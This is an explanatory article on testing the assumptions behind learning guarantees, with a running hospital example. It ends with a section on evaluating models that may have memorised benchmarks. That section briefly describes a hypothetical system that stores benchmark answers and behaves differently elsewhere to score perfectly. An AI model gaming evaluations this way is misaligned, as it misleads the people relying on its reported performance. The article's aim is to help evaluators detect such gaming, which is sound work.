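# Testing whether the assumptions behind a learning guarantee hold

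## What a learning guarantee assumes and what it means to test it

A learning guarantee is a theorem from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from examples. It bounds, with a stated probability, how often a trained system will err on new cases, provided that stated assumptions about the data hold. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testable Testing* that an algorithm designed under an assumption about its data has no theoretical guarantee if the assumption fails, and that samples often cannot show whether it has failed. Anyone who relies on a guarantee therefore needs to know which of its assumptions can be checked with data, and what passing a check establishes.

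A hospital might want to predict which patients need follow-up. Its analysts have 10,000 past records, each with 20 measurements and a label for whether the patient needed follow-up. They standardise each measurement, rescaling it to mean zero and standard deviation one, and fit a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the products and flags the patient if the total is positive. Theorists call this rule a halfspace because a flat boundary divides the space of measurements into a flagged side and an unflagged side.

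### One guarantee taken apart

The learner receives m labelled cases, each drawn independently from one distribution. It picks a rule from a hypothesis class, the set of rules it can choose from (here, all linear classifiers on d = 20 features). Let opt be the lowest error rate of any rule in the class. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample, the chosen rule has an error rate of at most opt + ε on new cases from the same distribution.

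The smallest possible ε depends on m and on the richness of the class. Richness is usually measured by the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The class of linear classifiers with 20 weights has VC dimension 20.

The standard proof uses uniform convergence, which means that, given enough cases, every rule in the class simultaneously has a training error close to its true error. Suppose the gap is at most ε/2 for every rule. The rule with the fewest training mistakes then has a true error at most ε/2 above its training error. Its training error is no higher than the best rule's training error, which is at most ε/2 above opt. Its true error is therefore at most opt + ε. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bounds the gap by √((v ln m + ln(1/δ)) / m), where v is the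 VC dimension. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.14. A classifier that errs on 10% of the training records would then err on at most 24% of new patients, and its true error would be within 0.27 (twice the unrounded gap) of the best linear rule's.

The number of cases a learner needs depends on how good the best rule in the class is assumed to be. In the realizable setting, some rule in the class labels every case correctly, so opt is zero. The agnostic setting doesn't assume this, and the learner need only do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) gives sample sizes on the order of (v ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε for realizable learning and (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² for agnostic learning. For the hospital, with ε and δ both at 0.05 and all constants set to one, that is about 1,260 records in the realizable setting and 9,200 in the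 agnostic setting.

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) covers the range between the two settings (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Its learner's error exceeds opt by at most a constant times [√(opt·(v + ln(1/δ))/m) + (v + ln(1/δ))/m], which matches the known lower bound up to the constant. When opt is zero, only the second term remains and the error falls like 1/m. When opt is a fixed positive number, the first term dominates and the excess falls like 1/√m. If opt is 0.1, the hospital's two terms add up to about 0.017, but the constant in the theorem is 7·10⁸, so for 10,000 records the bound is far above 1 and rules nothing out. The result settles how error shrinks with data, but it doesn't give the hospital a usable error figure. The learner in the proof is also impractical, because it works on a cube with one corner for each of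 the 2^m ways to label the sample.

### What the guarantee rests on

In plain words, the analysts may be relying on any of the following:

- The 10,000 records are independent of one another and come from a single population of patients.
- Once a change of coordinates has removed their correlations, the 20 measurements jointly follow a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
- Recorded labels are only occasionally wrong, and for no kind of patient are they wrong as often as half the time.
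- Some weighted sum of the measurements separates patients who need follow-up from the rest reasonably well.
- Future patients have measurements like those of past patients, and the same measurements still call for the same decision.

The error bounds above assume only that the examples are independent and that the population does not change. The Gaussian shape and the limit on label noise matter for computing the classifier in reasonable time. The bound is useful only if a good linear rule exists.

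If the records are not independent, m overstates the amount of evidence. If the 10,000 records were ten near-identical visits by each of 1,000 patients, the textbook formula should use m = 1,000, which would widen the gap from 0.14 to 0.38. Dependence can also come from outside the records. Hennig (2020), in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, gives the example of salespeople who attend a seminar together. They may learn from one another, and a test of the instructor's effect then comes out positive even though the instructor did nothing to cause the success.

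Assuming something about the input distribution (the marginal, which covers inputs without their labels) makes faster learning possible. When a perfect linear rule exists, a linear program finds one quickly. Wrong labels make the program's constraints contradictory, so this method no longer works. Balcan and Haghtalab cite a result of Guruswami and Raghavendra that even when some linear rule is nearly perfect, finding one that beats a coin flip by any fixed margin is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists if the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) reports that all known agnostic learners for halfspaces take time exponential in d if nothing is assumed about the inputs, while under a Gaussian distribution the time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε.

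A simple algorithm shows how a fast method relies on the shape of the data. It codes the labels as +1 and −1, multiplies each patient's vector of measurements by the label, and averages the results. For standard Gaussian inputs with clean labels, this average points in the direction of the correct weights. If the inputs spread further in one direction than in others, the average tilts away from the correct direction, and the algorithm returns it with no sign that it is wrong.

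Bad labels do similar damage. Balcan and Haghtalab explain that a small fraction of adversarial labels can add a component to the average at right angles to the correct direction. Theorists therefore often limit the noise. One common limit is Massart noise, in which each label has its own chance of being flipped, but that chance stays below a fixed level under one half. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) is a recent treatment. An agnostic bound can also hold while the classifier is wrong about the world, because the bound counts disagreements with the labels as recorded. If clinicians have consistently missed one kind of patient, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

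If the class contains no good rule, the guarantee still holds but is of little use. Suppose patients need follow-up when one particular reading is very low or very high, and the measurements are Gaussian. Each patient then has an equally common mirror image, with every reading the same distance from the average but on the opposite side. Both need the same decision, but a linear rule of the hospital's kind flags only one of them. Every such rule therefore misclassifies half of all patients, and more data will not help. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) treats checking for this problem as model selection, where the aim is to learn whether a halfspace fits before training one.

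Deployment can break the guarantee in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose the classifier errs on 4% of patients under seventy and 30% of those over seventy. If one patient in ten is over seventy, its overall error is 6.6%. If the hospital then takes over a geriatric ward and six in ten are over seventy, the error rises to 19.6%, although no patient's correct label has changed. Under concept shift, the labelling rule changes, though the inputs may look exactly as before. For example, new medical guidance might lower the threshold for follow-up.

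*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) notes that models for detecting skin cancer and pneumonia have often failed to carry over to new settings for similar reasons. The paper defines λ as the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in the class achieves. If new guidance reverses the correct decision for a fifth of patients and the mix of patients stays the same, every rule is wrong about each of those patients either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.2.

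### What a test is, and what a pass is worth

A test is a procedure, fixed in advance, that takes a sample and either accepts or rejects an assumption. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects when the assumption holds. Its power is the probability that it rejects when a given violation is present. Power depends on the violation and the sample size, so describing a test as "powerful" is incomplete unless the violation is specified.

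To test the assumption that all the records come from one population, the analysts split them by date into halves of 5,000 and compare the average of one standardised measurement. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.02, so a test that rejects the assumption when they differ by more than 0.039 has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test's power is above 99% against a true drift of 0.1 standard deviations, but 17% against a drift of 0.02. If the average stays the same while two of the measurements become more strongly correlated, the test still rejects about 5% of the time, as it would if nothing had changed.

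This is why a pass does not show that the assumption is true. Hennig interprets a non-rejection as meaning only that the data contain no evidence of a departure in the direction the test statistic measures. Other departures remain possible, and some models cannot be rejected by any amount of data. *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice* adds that a significance test does not measure how strongly the data support the assumption, or how plausible the assumption is given the data. In the drift test, suppose an analyst considers no drift and a drift of 0.02 equally likely beforehand. The test accepts 95% of the time when there is no drift and 83% of the time when the drift is 0.02, so a pass raises the probability of no drift only from 50% to 53%. If the alternative were a drift of 0.1, the same pass would raise it above 99%.

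A rejection should also be interpreted carefully. With a million records, the same kind of test would almost certainly detect a drift of 0.02 standard deviations, which is unlikely to matter to any patient.

### Testing the assumption, or only what the guarantee needs from it

Hennig points out that a statistical method can be run whether or not its model assumptions hold, and the same is true of learning algorithms. The assumptions are needed to guarantee the performance that the theory derives from them, though some violations barely affect that performance. His example is a method for continuous data applied to numbers rounded to two decimal places.

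Rounding also shows how strict a test of the assumption itself can be. The standard measure of the difference between two distributions is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose the hospital's measurements are Gaussian until the software rounds them to two decimals. The event "every reading is a multiple of 0.01" then has probability one in the records and probability zero under the Gaussian, so the distance is 1, the largest possible value. The harm to a linear classifier is negligible, however, because rounding moves each of 20 readings by at most 0.005, which changes the fraction of patients flagged by any linear rule by less than one percentage point.

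It is therefore natural to restrict the events that count. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) defines fooling distance as the largest gap in probability that any rule from a chosen class can detect. If the class contains all yes/no rules, this is total variation distance. In the paper's example, the data are medical features of patients with some disease, the reference distribution is uniform, and the class is small decision trees. Passing the test means that there is no strong evidence of a simple rule that picks out an overrepresented group. Restricting the class also greatly reduces the data needed. No finite sample can test in total variation distance whether arbitrary continuous data are Gaussian, whereas a test against a class of VC dimension v needs on the order of v/ε² samples. For linear rules on 20 measurements and ε = 0.1,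 that is 2,000 times a constant, which the hospital's archive could supply if the constant is small.

The tradeoff is a narrower conclusion. Even if no linear rule can distinguish the data from Gaussian data, a decision tree may distinguish them easily, so analysts who later replace the linear classifier have to test again.

Research on such checks comes from statistics, theoretical computer science and machine-learning practice. In specification testing, which comes from statistics, an analyst looks for evidence in the data against a chosen model, usually before trusting an inference drawn from it. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, call the advice to do so "statistical folklore" and ask whether it improves the final result. Testable learning began in theoretical computer science with Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, who design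 the test and the learning algorithm together. They require that accepted data seldom lead to a bad output from the learner, and that the test probably accept when the assumption about the inputs holds. Shift detection, which grew out of machine-learning practice, compares training data with deployment data, either as a whole or one input at a time. Klivans and colleagues combined it with testable learning by giving the learner unlabelled inputs from deployment and allowing it to reject them.

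## Which assumptions data can check

A test can refute an assumption only if violations produce samples that look different from those the assumption allows. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2023) gives the exact limit for a test that must decide between two distributions. The test's false-alarm rate and its probability of missing the violation add up to at least 1 − t, where t is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The same limit applies to whole samples, with each sample treated as a single observation. For example, if the total variation distance between two distributions of 10,000-record samples is 0.2, the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least 0.8, compared with 1 for a coin toss that ignores the data.

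Violations of some assumptions can be detected with a few thousand records. For others, the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The rest can be violated in ways that are undetectable at any sample size.

### Averages and simple relationships

The easiest assumptions to refute concern a single number. If one of the hospital's measurements is Gaussian, 0.27% of its readings lie more than three standard deviations from the average. That is 27 of the 10,000 records, give or take about 5. Finding 60 such readings in the archive would refute the assumption, and the check is equally easy whether each record has 20 measurements or 2,000.

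Analysts can also easily check whether two recorded quantities are related. Suppose they assume that weekend admission is unrelated to the need for follow-up. They compute the difference in follow-up rates between weekend and weekday patients, then shuffle the weekend markers among the patients 999 times and recompute the difference each time. If the assumption holds, the real arrangement of markers is as likely as any of the shuffled ones, so its difference ranks among the 50 largest of the 1,000 at most 5% of the time. Shah and Peters (2018) point out in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this kind of permutation test keeps to its false-alarm rate whatever the distributions are.

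Checking an average takes few records only when something limits the values. Suppose analysts want to test, at the 5% level, whether follow-up at a hospital costs €1,000 per patient on average, and the true average is €500. A second hospital has the same costs, except that one patient in a million costs about €500 million. Its average is €1,000, so the assumption holds there and the test may reject it at most 5% of the time. But 99% of the time, 10,000 records from the second hospital contain no such patient and look just like records from the first. The test's chance of rejecting the false assumption at the first hospital is therefore at most 0.05/0.99, or 5.05%. Making the expensive patient rarer and costlier brings this limit down to 5%.

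Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that every test of a mean has this problem, so no such test has power above its false-alarm rate against any alternative. The theorem applies when every distribution under consideration has a finite mean, every number is the mean of one of them, and any mixture of two of them is also under consideration. Even when costs are known to be nonnegative, no finite sample gives a useful upper confidence bound on the mean. Chen (2023) treats this case in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

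A classifier's error rate counts each case as 0 (correct) or 1 (wrong), so a type of patient who appears once in a million cases can change the rate by at most one in a million.

### Inputs spread evenly over many features

The Gaussian assumption is far harder to check because it concerns all 20 measurements jointly. Suppose the analysts record only whether each reading is above or below its median. If the measurements are independent Gaussians, all 2^20 patterns (about a million) are equally likely, so the distribution is uniform over d = 20 binary features.

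Now suppose that a randomly chosen half of the patterns never occur and the other half are twice as common. This distribution is at distance 0.5 from uniform. Yet analysts can distinguish the two only by repeated patterns, because every list of m different patterns from m patients is equally probable under both distributions. With 100 patients, the chance of any repeat is below 1% even when half the patterns are missing, so no test does noticeably better than guessing.

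Repeats become common once the number of pairs of patients, about m²/2, is comparable to the number of patterns, so m has to be on the order of 2^(d/2). This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. The hospital's 10,000 records would contain about 48 matching pairs if the patterns were uniform and 95 if half of them were missing. Random variation is about 7, so counting pairs is enough to distinguish the two cases.

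Smaller violations take more data to detect. One way to construct a violation at distance ε is to group the patterns into pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which pattern becomes more common, by a factor of 1 + 2ε, and which becomes less common, by a factor of 1 − 2ε. For ε = 0.1, this raises the expected number of pairs of patients with matching patterns by only 4%. With 102,400 patients, the expected number is about 5,000 under the uniform distribution and 5,200 under the altered one, with random variation of about 71. A test that rejects uniformity when the count exceeds 5,100 is wrong about 8% of the time in either case.

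Paninski proved in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* that a sample on the order of 2^(d/2)/ε² is both sufficient and necessary. For ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, this is about 100,000 records for 20 features and 10^17 for 100 features, more than ten million times the world's population. His lower bound also implies that, with the hospital's 10,000 records, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has power of at most about 25% against at least one of the altered distributions at distance 0.1.

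A better statistic would reduce the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor. Paninski's test counts the patterns that appear exactly once. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, showed that counting pairs of matching samples is also optimal up to a constant factor. Testing still takes far fewer samples than estimating the whole distribution, which according to Canonne takes on the order of 2^d/ε² samples, or about 100 million for d = 20 and ε = 0.1.

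Checking an assumption can take so much work that making the assumption no longer saves any. Chen and colleagues give the example of testing whether a yes/no rule with d features is monotone, meaning that switching a feature from no to yes never switches the answer from yes to no. If the inputs are uniform, the best test evaluates the rule roughly √d times. With no assumption about the inputs, the number of evaluations is exponential in d. But checking that the inputs are uniform also takes a number of samples exponential in d.

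### Continuous inputs with a Gaussian shape

Continuous data can take infinitely many values, so no finite sample is large enough. For example, a new distribution could pick points at random, with replacement, from a fixed list of a trillion points drawn from the 20-dimensional Gaussian. Its total variation distance from the Gaussian would be 1, for the same reason as with the readings rounded to two decimals.

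In a sample of 10,000 records from the new distribution, the chance that any point appears twice is about 1 in 20,000. If none does, the records are 10,000 independent Gaussian draws, so no test can detect that they came from a list. A larger sample could contain repeats from this list, but a long enough list would make repeats unlikely again. So for every sample size, there is a violation at distance 1 that the sample almost never reveals.

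The same problem arises for distributions with a density, which may be more realistic for real measurements than a list of points. If we divide the space into a trillion cells that are equally probable under the Gaussian, remove half of them at random, and double the density on the rest, the result has a density and lies at distance 0.5 from the Gaussian. However, a sample gives no evidence of the difference until two records fall into the same cell. Canonne calls the testing problem "trivially impossible" without further assumptions about the density, and credits the result to Le Cam (1973).

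Using a less strict distance helps only partly. Earth-mover distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so the trillion-point list is close to the Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan note that a known test for this distance works when the data lie within a bounded box, but its running time is exponential in d, and no test can do substantially better.

Data can still refute the Gaussian assumption. Sixty readings beyond three standard deviations, for example, count against it. But no sample can give the analysts evidence that the distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation distance.

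### Independence of the records

Some kinds of dependence are easy to detect. For example, if each patient's reading tends to resemble the previous patient's, neighbouring records will be correlated, and 10,000 records are enough to estimate that correlation to within about 0.02.

Freedman (2009), in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives*, argues that no test of independence works against dependence in general. If the records can depend on one another in any way, the archive is a single draw from a distribution over whole archives. The missing-cells construction then divides the space of possible archives into small cells, each equally probable under independence, and removes half of them at random. The records are dependent under the remaining distribution, but when averaged over the choice of cells, one archive drawn from it has exactly the distribution of independent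 records. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects these violations 5% of the time on average.

Freedman then assumes that the records are independent and shows that, in general, a test cannot establish that they all come from the same distribution. Suppose each patient had a personal distribution that allowed only one reading, the one in the archive. The records would be independent but differently distributed. If those fixed readings had originally been drawn from one population, nothing in the archive would show that the distributions differed. His theorems also cover the assumptions that a distribution is continuous and that it has a density. He concludes that diagnostics have little power unless the analyst can define the alternatives narrowly.

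Exchangeability, the property that every ordering of the records is equally probable, raises a subtler problem. Suppose a coin toss sets the hospital's follow-up rate at 10% or 30% before any patient arrives, and patients then need follow-up independently at that rate. The labels are exchangeable but not independent, because when the rate is unknown, a patient's chance of needing follow-up is 20%, but it rises to 25% if the previous patient needed it.

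One archive cannot reveal this dependence, because the coin was flipped only once. The labels look exactly like independent draws at either 10% or 30%. A test that rejects independent draws at most 5% of the time, whatever their rate, must therefore also reject the exchangeable labels at most 5% of the time. De Finetti's theorem extends this argument to every infinite exchangeable sequence, because each one can be generated by picking a distribution at random and then drawing the records independently from it.

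This matters little for new patients at the same hospital, because the error bound holds for whichever rate the coin selected. The bound doesn't carry over to a second hospital with its own coin toss, and more records from the first hospital cannot show how much the rates vary between hospitals.

### An unchanged labelling rule

Without labels from deployment, the analysts cannot detect concept shift from their labelled archive and the measurements of new patients. For example, a classifier that errs on 4% of new patients under the old labelling rule would err on 96% if new guidance reversed every decision. The archive and the new measurements would have the same distribution in either case.

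Any alarm based on these data goes off with the same probability in both worlds. If it detects the reversal 90% of the time, its false-alarm rate is also 90%. An analyst who uses the data to estimate the classifier's error on new patients must be off by at least 46 percentage points in one of the two worlds. A larger sample or better algorithm doesn't help, because the data contain no information about which world they came from. The argument also applies if the guidance reverses decisions for only one group of patients, though the possible error is then smaller.

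Labels from new patients can be used to measure the new error rate, but not to test in general whether the labelling rule has changed. An unchanged rule means that once the measurements are known, the period (before or after deployment) gives no further information about the label, which is a claim of conditional independence. Shah and Peters proved that when the conditioning variable is continuous, as the measurements are here, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every conditionally independent distribution has at most 5% power against any alternative. This holds at every sample size, even if all the values lie within a known range.

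They prove this by hiding one variable in the distant decimal places of another. Suppose the rule has changed between two periods. Now imagine a rival world where a distant decimal of each patient's blood pressure encodes the period, and one permanent rule reads that decimal and gives the old or new decision accordingly. In that world only the inputs changed, and by a minute amount. A test cannot just check the decimal, because there are many places and ways to hide the period, and for any given test at least one of them goes undetected. The test must seldom reject in the rival world, because the rule there never changed, so it must also seldom reject in the real one.

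The result depends on the measurements being continuous. If the rule used only a patient's ten-year age band, the analysts could compare follow-up rates before and after deployment within each band. With 20 continuous measurements, no two patients match exactly, so the analysts can't make this comparison without assuming that similar patients need similar decisions.

Some published tests of conditional independence do have power, but for each distribution that satisfies the assumption, their false-alarm rate is guaranteed only to approach 5% as the sample grows. The sample size needed depends on the distribution. Shah and Peters warn that at any given sample size, some of these distributions can still produce a false-alarm rate well above 5%.

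### Ways around the limits

The table runs roughly from the assumptions that are cheapest to refute to those that are out of reach.

| Assumption | Data needed | What can be concluded |
|---|---|---|
| An average of values in a known range, such as an error rate | On the order of 1/ε² cases, whatever d is | The average lies within ε of the estimate, with high probability |
| Two recorded quantities are unrelated | A paired sample and a permutation test | A rejection counts against the assumption at a known false-alarm rate; a pass covers only the kind of relationship measured |
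| Successive records are uncorrelated | One ordered archive | Any correlation is small; other dependence remains possible |
| Inputs are uniform over d binary features | On the order of 2^(d/2)/ε² records | A distribution further than ε from uniform would seldom pass |
| Inputs are Gaussian, in total variation distance | No finite sample is enough | Particular departures can refute it; no pass shows closeness |
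| An average of values without a known limit | No finite sample is enough | Nothing, until something limits rare large values |
| Records are independent, not merely exchangeable | Several separately generated archives | How much the underlying distribution varies between archives |
| The labelling rule is unchanged, given unlabelled inputs | No number of unlabelled inputs is enough | Nothing about the rule |
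| The labelling rule is unchanged, given labels and continuous inputs | No finite sample is enough without restrictions | The new error rate, but not whether the rule changed |

One way around these limits is to restrict the distributions that count as possible. Bun and colleagues list cases where this allows efficient testing, including one-dimensional data with a log-concave density. Such a density has a single peak and no gaps, so missing cells cannot go unnoticed.

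For conditional independence, Shah and Peters restrict the problem by assuming that regression works well enough. To test whether the labelling rule has changed, the analysts would predict both the label and the period from the measurements, then multiply the two prediction errors for each patient. If the measurements explain everything the label and the period have in common, these products average to about zero. The test is valid for large samples if the product of the two estimated regressions' mean squared errors is well below 1/m and some milder conditions hold. With 10,000 records, the product is small enough if each mean squared error is well below 0.01.

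This test can miss a change that goes in opposite directions in different groups. If new guidance makes follow-up more common among younger patients and less common among older ones, for example, the products can cancel out. The test's false-alarm rate depends on how good the regressions are, which the analysts have to judge from their knowledge of the problem.

Analysts can also collect a different kind of data. Labels from deployment show the new error rate, and archives from 50 hospitals show how much follow-up rates vary. Analysts who control how cases arise can do more. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable when the conditional distribution of one variable is known, as it is when patients are randomly assigned to treatments. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan mention that some users can generate inputs from the assumed distribution and ask for labels, so the input assumption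 holds by construction.

Bun and colleagues also describe conditional sampling, which lets the analyst request random cases from a chosen subset. If half of the 2^d patterns are missing, the analyst can pick two patterns at random and request 20 cases from that pair. About half the time, one pattern is missing and the other is not, so all 20 cases are identical. Under the uniform distribution, that would happen about twice in a million tries. Testing a handful of pairs is therefore enough to tell the two distributions apart, even with 100 features, but few hospitals could request patients this way.

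When neither route is open, the analysts can test only the properties that the guarantee uses. The uniform convergence bound for 20 weights implies that, almost certainly, every linear rule flags the same share of the trillion-point list as of the Gaussian, to within about 0.00003. A test that measures fooling distance against linear rules may therefore accept the list, and the learner loses almost nothing. For halfspaces, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan compare the data's low-degree moments (the averages of the measurements and of their products) with those of a Gaussian. For 20 measurements, there are 230 moments up to degree two and 10,625 up to degree four. The work grows quickly with the degree, but for any fixed degree it grows only polynomially with the number of features.

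## Checking error on held-out labelled data

The easiest check is to measure the error directly instead of testing the assumptions. The analysts run the classifier on labelled cases that played no part in choosing it and count its mistakes. Suppose the hospital labels its next 10,000 patients for this purpose. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an average of m independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). Setting this bound to 5% with m = 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014. If the classifier errs on 8% of the new cases, its true error rate lies between 6.6% and 9.4%, with 95% confidence.

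The uniform convergence bound for 10,000 training records gave a gap of 0.14, ten times as wide as the held-out margin of ±0.014, because it has to cover every rule in the class. In the held-out test, the analysts fix the rule before the fresh cases arrive, so the formula doesn't include the number of features or the VC dimension. It doesn't depend on the shape of the input distribution either. For very accurate classifiers, even ±0.014 is wider than necessary. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh cases, the analysts can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 0.03%.

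The interval is valid only if the cases are independent. If they were ten near-identical visits by each of 1,000 patients, it would have to widen to ±0.043. The cases must also have had no influence on the choice of classifier. Analysts who compare 100 finished classifiers on the same cases and keep the best need an interval that holds for all 100 at once, which is ±0.020. If they retrain after seeing the results, that interval is no longer valid, because the later classifiers depend on the held-out cases.

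### Why this settles the realizable case

In the realizable setting, the best rule in the class has zero error (opt = 0), so the guarantee is that the classifier's error is at most ε, and held-out cases measure that error. Suppose the hospital wants an error rate of at most 5%. It runs the learner with a target error of 2% and accepts the classifier if it errs on at most 3.6% of the 10,000 fresh cases.

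If the classifier passes, the analysts can be 95% confident that its true error is below 5%, whether or not the inputs are Gaussian. If the learner's assumptions hold and it meets its 2% target, the observed error will almost always be under 3.4%, so the check will rarely reject a learner that worked. The analysts therefore don't need a separate test of the inputs. If the classifier fails, they can't tell from the error rate whether the inputs weren't Gaussian or no perfect rule existed.

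### What held-out error leaves open in the agnostic case

The agnostic guarantee of opt + ε bounds a learner's error relative to opt, the lowest error of any rule in the class, which held-out error does not directly measure. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give the example of a learner that runs with ε = 0.01 and produces a classifier with a held-out error close to 0.25. A nearly perfect rule may exist that the learner missed because the inputs violated its assumption. Or the assumption may hold and the learner may have met its guarantee, because every rule in the class errs on at least 24% of cases. A valid test of the assumption should reject in the first case and accept in the second, but the held-out error is about 0.25 in both.

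More held-out data would only make the 0.25 estimate more precise. The analysts also need a lower bound on opt. In principle they could get one from the training records, because uniform convergence implies that opt is at least the lowest training error of any rule in the class, minus the gap. But computing that lowest training error requires the same NP-hard search that led them to assume Gaussian inputs.

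Trying other learners can show that the original one failed, as it did if another method finds a linear rule with an error of 0.10. If five other methods all stop near 0.25, the original learner may still have failed, because the others may share its assumption. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan also prove that for some classes, any tester-learner pair (a test and a learner designed together) takes far longer to run than the best known learner alone, which rules out a fast general method based on held-out error.

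If the hospital only needs an error rate below 5%, a classifier with a 3% error rate passes and one with 25% fails, regardless of how well other linear rules could do. Near-optimality matters when someone draws a conclusion from a disappointing result. For example, the hospital might decide that its 20 measurements don't contain enough information and pay for a new blood test, even though a better linear rule exists for the same measurements.

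### When the system may have seen the test cases

Even a claim about absolute error assumes that the test cases were unseen. The hospital can ensure this by waiting for new patients. Developers who train a language model on much of the public internet often can't, because published tests (benchmarks) and their sources are on the internet too.

*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) examines how much an evaluator can learn from a benchmark that the system may have memorised. The evaluator knows the benchmark's questions and correct answers and sees the system's answers, but has no other access to the system. The system may have been built in any way.

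His impossibility argument compares two systems that answer every benchmark question identically. On all other inputs, one is always right and the other always wrong, so their error rates differ by the share of real use that falls outside the benchmark. As with the hospital's reversed guidance, the evaluator sees the same data either way, so the estimate for one system must be off by at least half that difference. If the benchmark covers 40% of real queries, the estimate can be off by 30 percentage points. With continuous inputs, such as the hospital's measurements, any finite benchmark covers 0% of real use, and the estimate can be off by 50 points.

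Black-box evaluation without fresh cases can therefore be accurate only if a limited number of inputs make up nearly all of real use. Talwar calls such distributions amenable. He also proves the converse, that a large enough benchmark gives an accurate estimate for an amenable distribution even if the system has memorised the whole benchmark, because a memorised answer to a question users ask is still correct. His example is a transit agency's chatbot, which has to handle "How much is a monthly pass?" however often that question appears in its training data. Removing the question from the test because it appears there would make the test less accurate.

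Word frequencies show how concentrated real data can be. In a Reddit dataset with 4.2 billion word occurrences and 3.46 million distinct words, the 1,000 most common words account for nearly three quarters of the occurrences, the top 10,000 for nearly 93% and the top 100,000 for nearly 99%. By the two-system argument, a test on only the top 1,000 words could misjudge a system by about 13 percentage points, and a test on the top 100,000 by only about half a point. Talwar suggests that a moderate list of words might be enough to evaluate a text-to-speech system for English. This works to the extent that a word's pronunciation doesn't depend on the sentence around it. He also cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks. This is weaker evidence of concentration, because a system can handle one prompt well and fail on another prompt for the same task.

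Even when real use is concentrated on a limited set of inputs, an old benchmark can need far more cases than a fresh sample. If k inputs make up all of real use and the labels are yes/no, Talwar's theorem requires on the order of k/ε² cases, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for fresh cases, where ε is the permitted error. With k = 1,000 and ε = 0.15, his formula gives about 770,000 cases at 95% confidence, compared with 82 fresh cases. He shows that the extra factor of k is unavoidable in the worst case, because a system can make its mistakes on inputs that happen to be rarer in the benchmark than in real use.

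The evaluator can check concentration by listing the most common inputs in one sample, then counting how many inputs in a separate sample are missing from the list. Talwar builds this count into an evaluator whose upper and lower bounds on the error are valid for every distribution. If the inputs are not concentrated, the bounds are wide. For the hospital, they would run from about 0 to 1, because no two patients have the same 20 measurements.

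### What extra queries add

Evaluators can often send the system new inputs beyond those in a fixed benchmark, even when they don't have the correct answers. Talwar shows that this helps if the true rule belongs to a known, suitably structured class.

Suppose the inputs are strings of d random bits, and the correct label indicates whether the number of ones in some hidden set of positions is odd. Such a rule is called a parity. A system could store the right answers for the benchmark and follow a different parity everywhere else. It would score perfectly on the benchmark, and it would also pass a test of whether it behaves almost like a parity.

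A procedure called a self-corrector exposes stored benchmark answers. To find the general rule's answer for a benchmark input x, the evaluator picks a random string r and flips the bits of x wherever r has a one. She then asks the system about the resulting string and about r itself. For any parity, the label of x is odd exactly when one of these two answers is odd and the other is even. Each query on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the stored answers don't affect the result. If the system departs from its general rule on 5% of inputs, each pair of queries gives the rule's answer at least 90% of the time, and a majority vote over several pairs is nearly certain to give it. The evaluator then compares the results with the benchmark's labels, and uses fresh unlabelled inputs to measure how often the system departs from its general rule.

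For parities this takes on the order of d/ε² labelled cases, up to logarithmic factors, and about as many unlabelled ones. The estimate is never much below the true error but can exceed it by a constant factor. There must also be enough labelled cases to determine the hidden rule, however many extra queries the evaluator makes. Talwar gives similar results for rules that depend on only a few features. He has none for language, though he remarks that shuffling multiple-choice options, as some evaluators do, is somewhat similar in spirit.

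His negative results all allow for a system that is as bad as possible on cases nobody has tested, and real systems are rarely like that. He cites Recht and colleagues, who collected fresh test images and found that image classifiers did noticeably worse on them than on the established benchmarks, but ranked in largely the same order. A benchmark that has been used on many systems can therefore still rank them while overstating how well each will do. A hundred fresh labelled cases, with a margin of error of ±0.14, are more useful than a very large number of old ones for estimating an error rate that someone intends to rely on.

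### Testing whether a benchmark was in the training data

When no fresh cases are available, an auditor can at least look for evidence that the model trained on the old ones. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes three common tests, and the auditor's access determines which are possible. Searching for shared word sequences requires the training text itself. The other two tests require the probabilities that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). One measures perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. The other averages the log-probabilities of the least predictable 20% of tokens, on the theory that even these become more predictable once a model has trained on the text.

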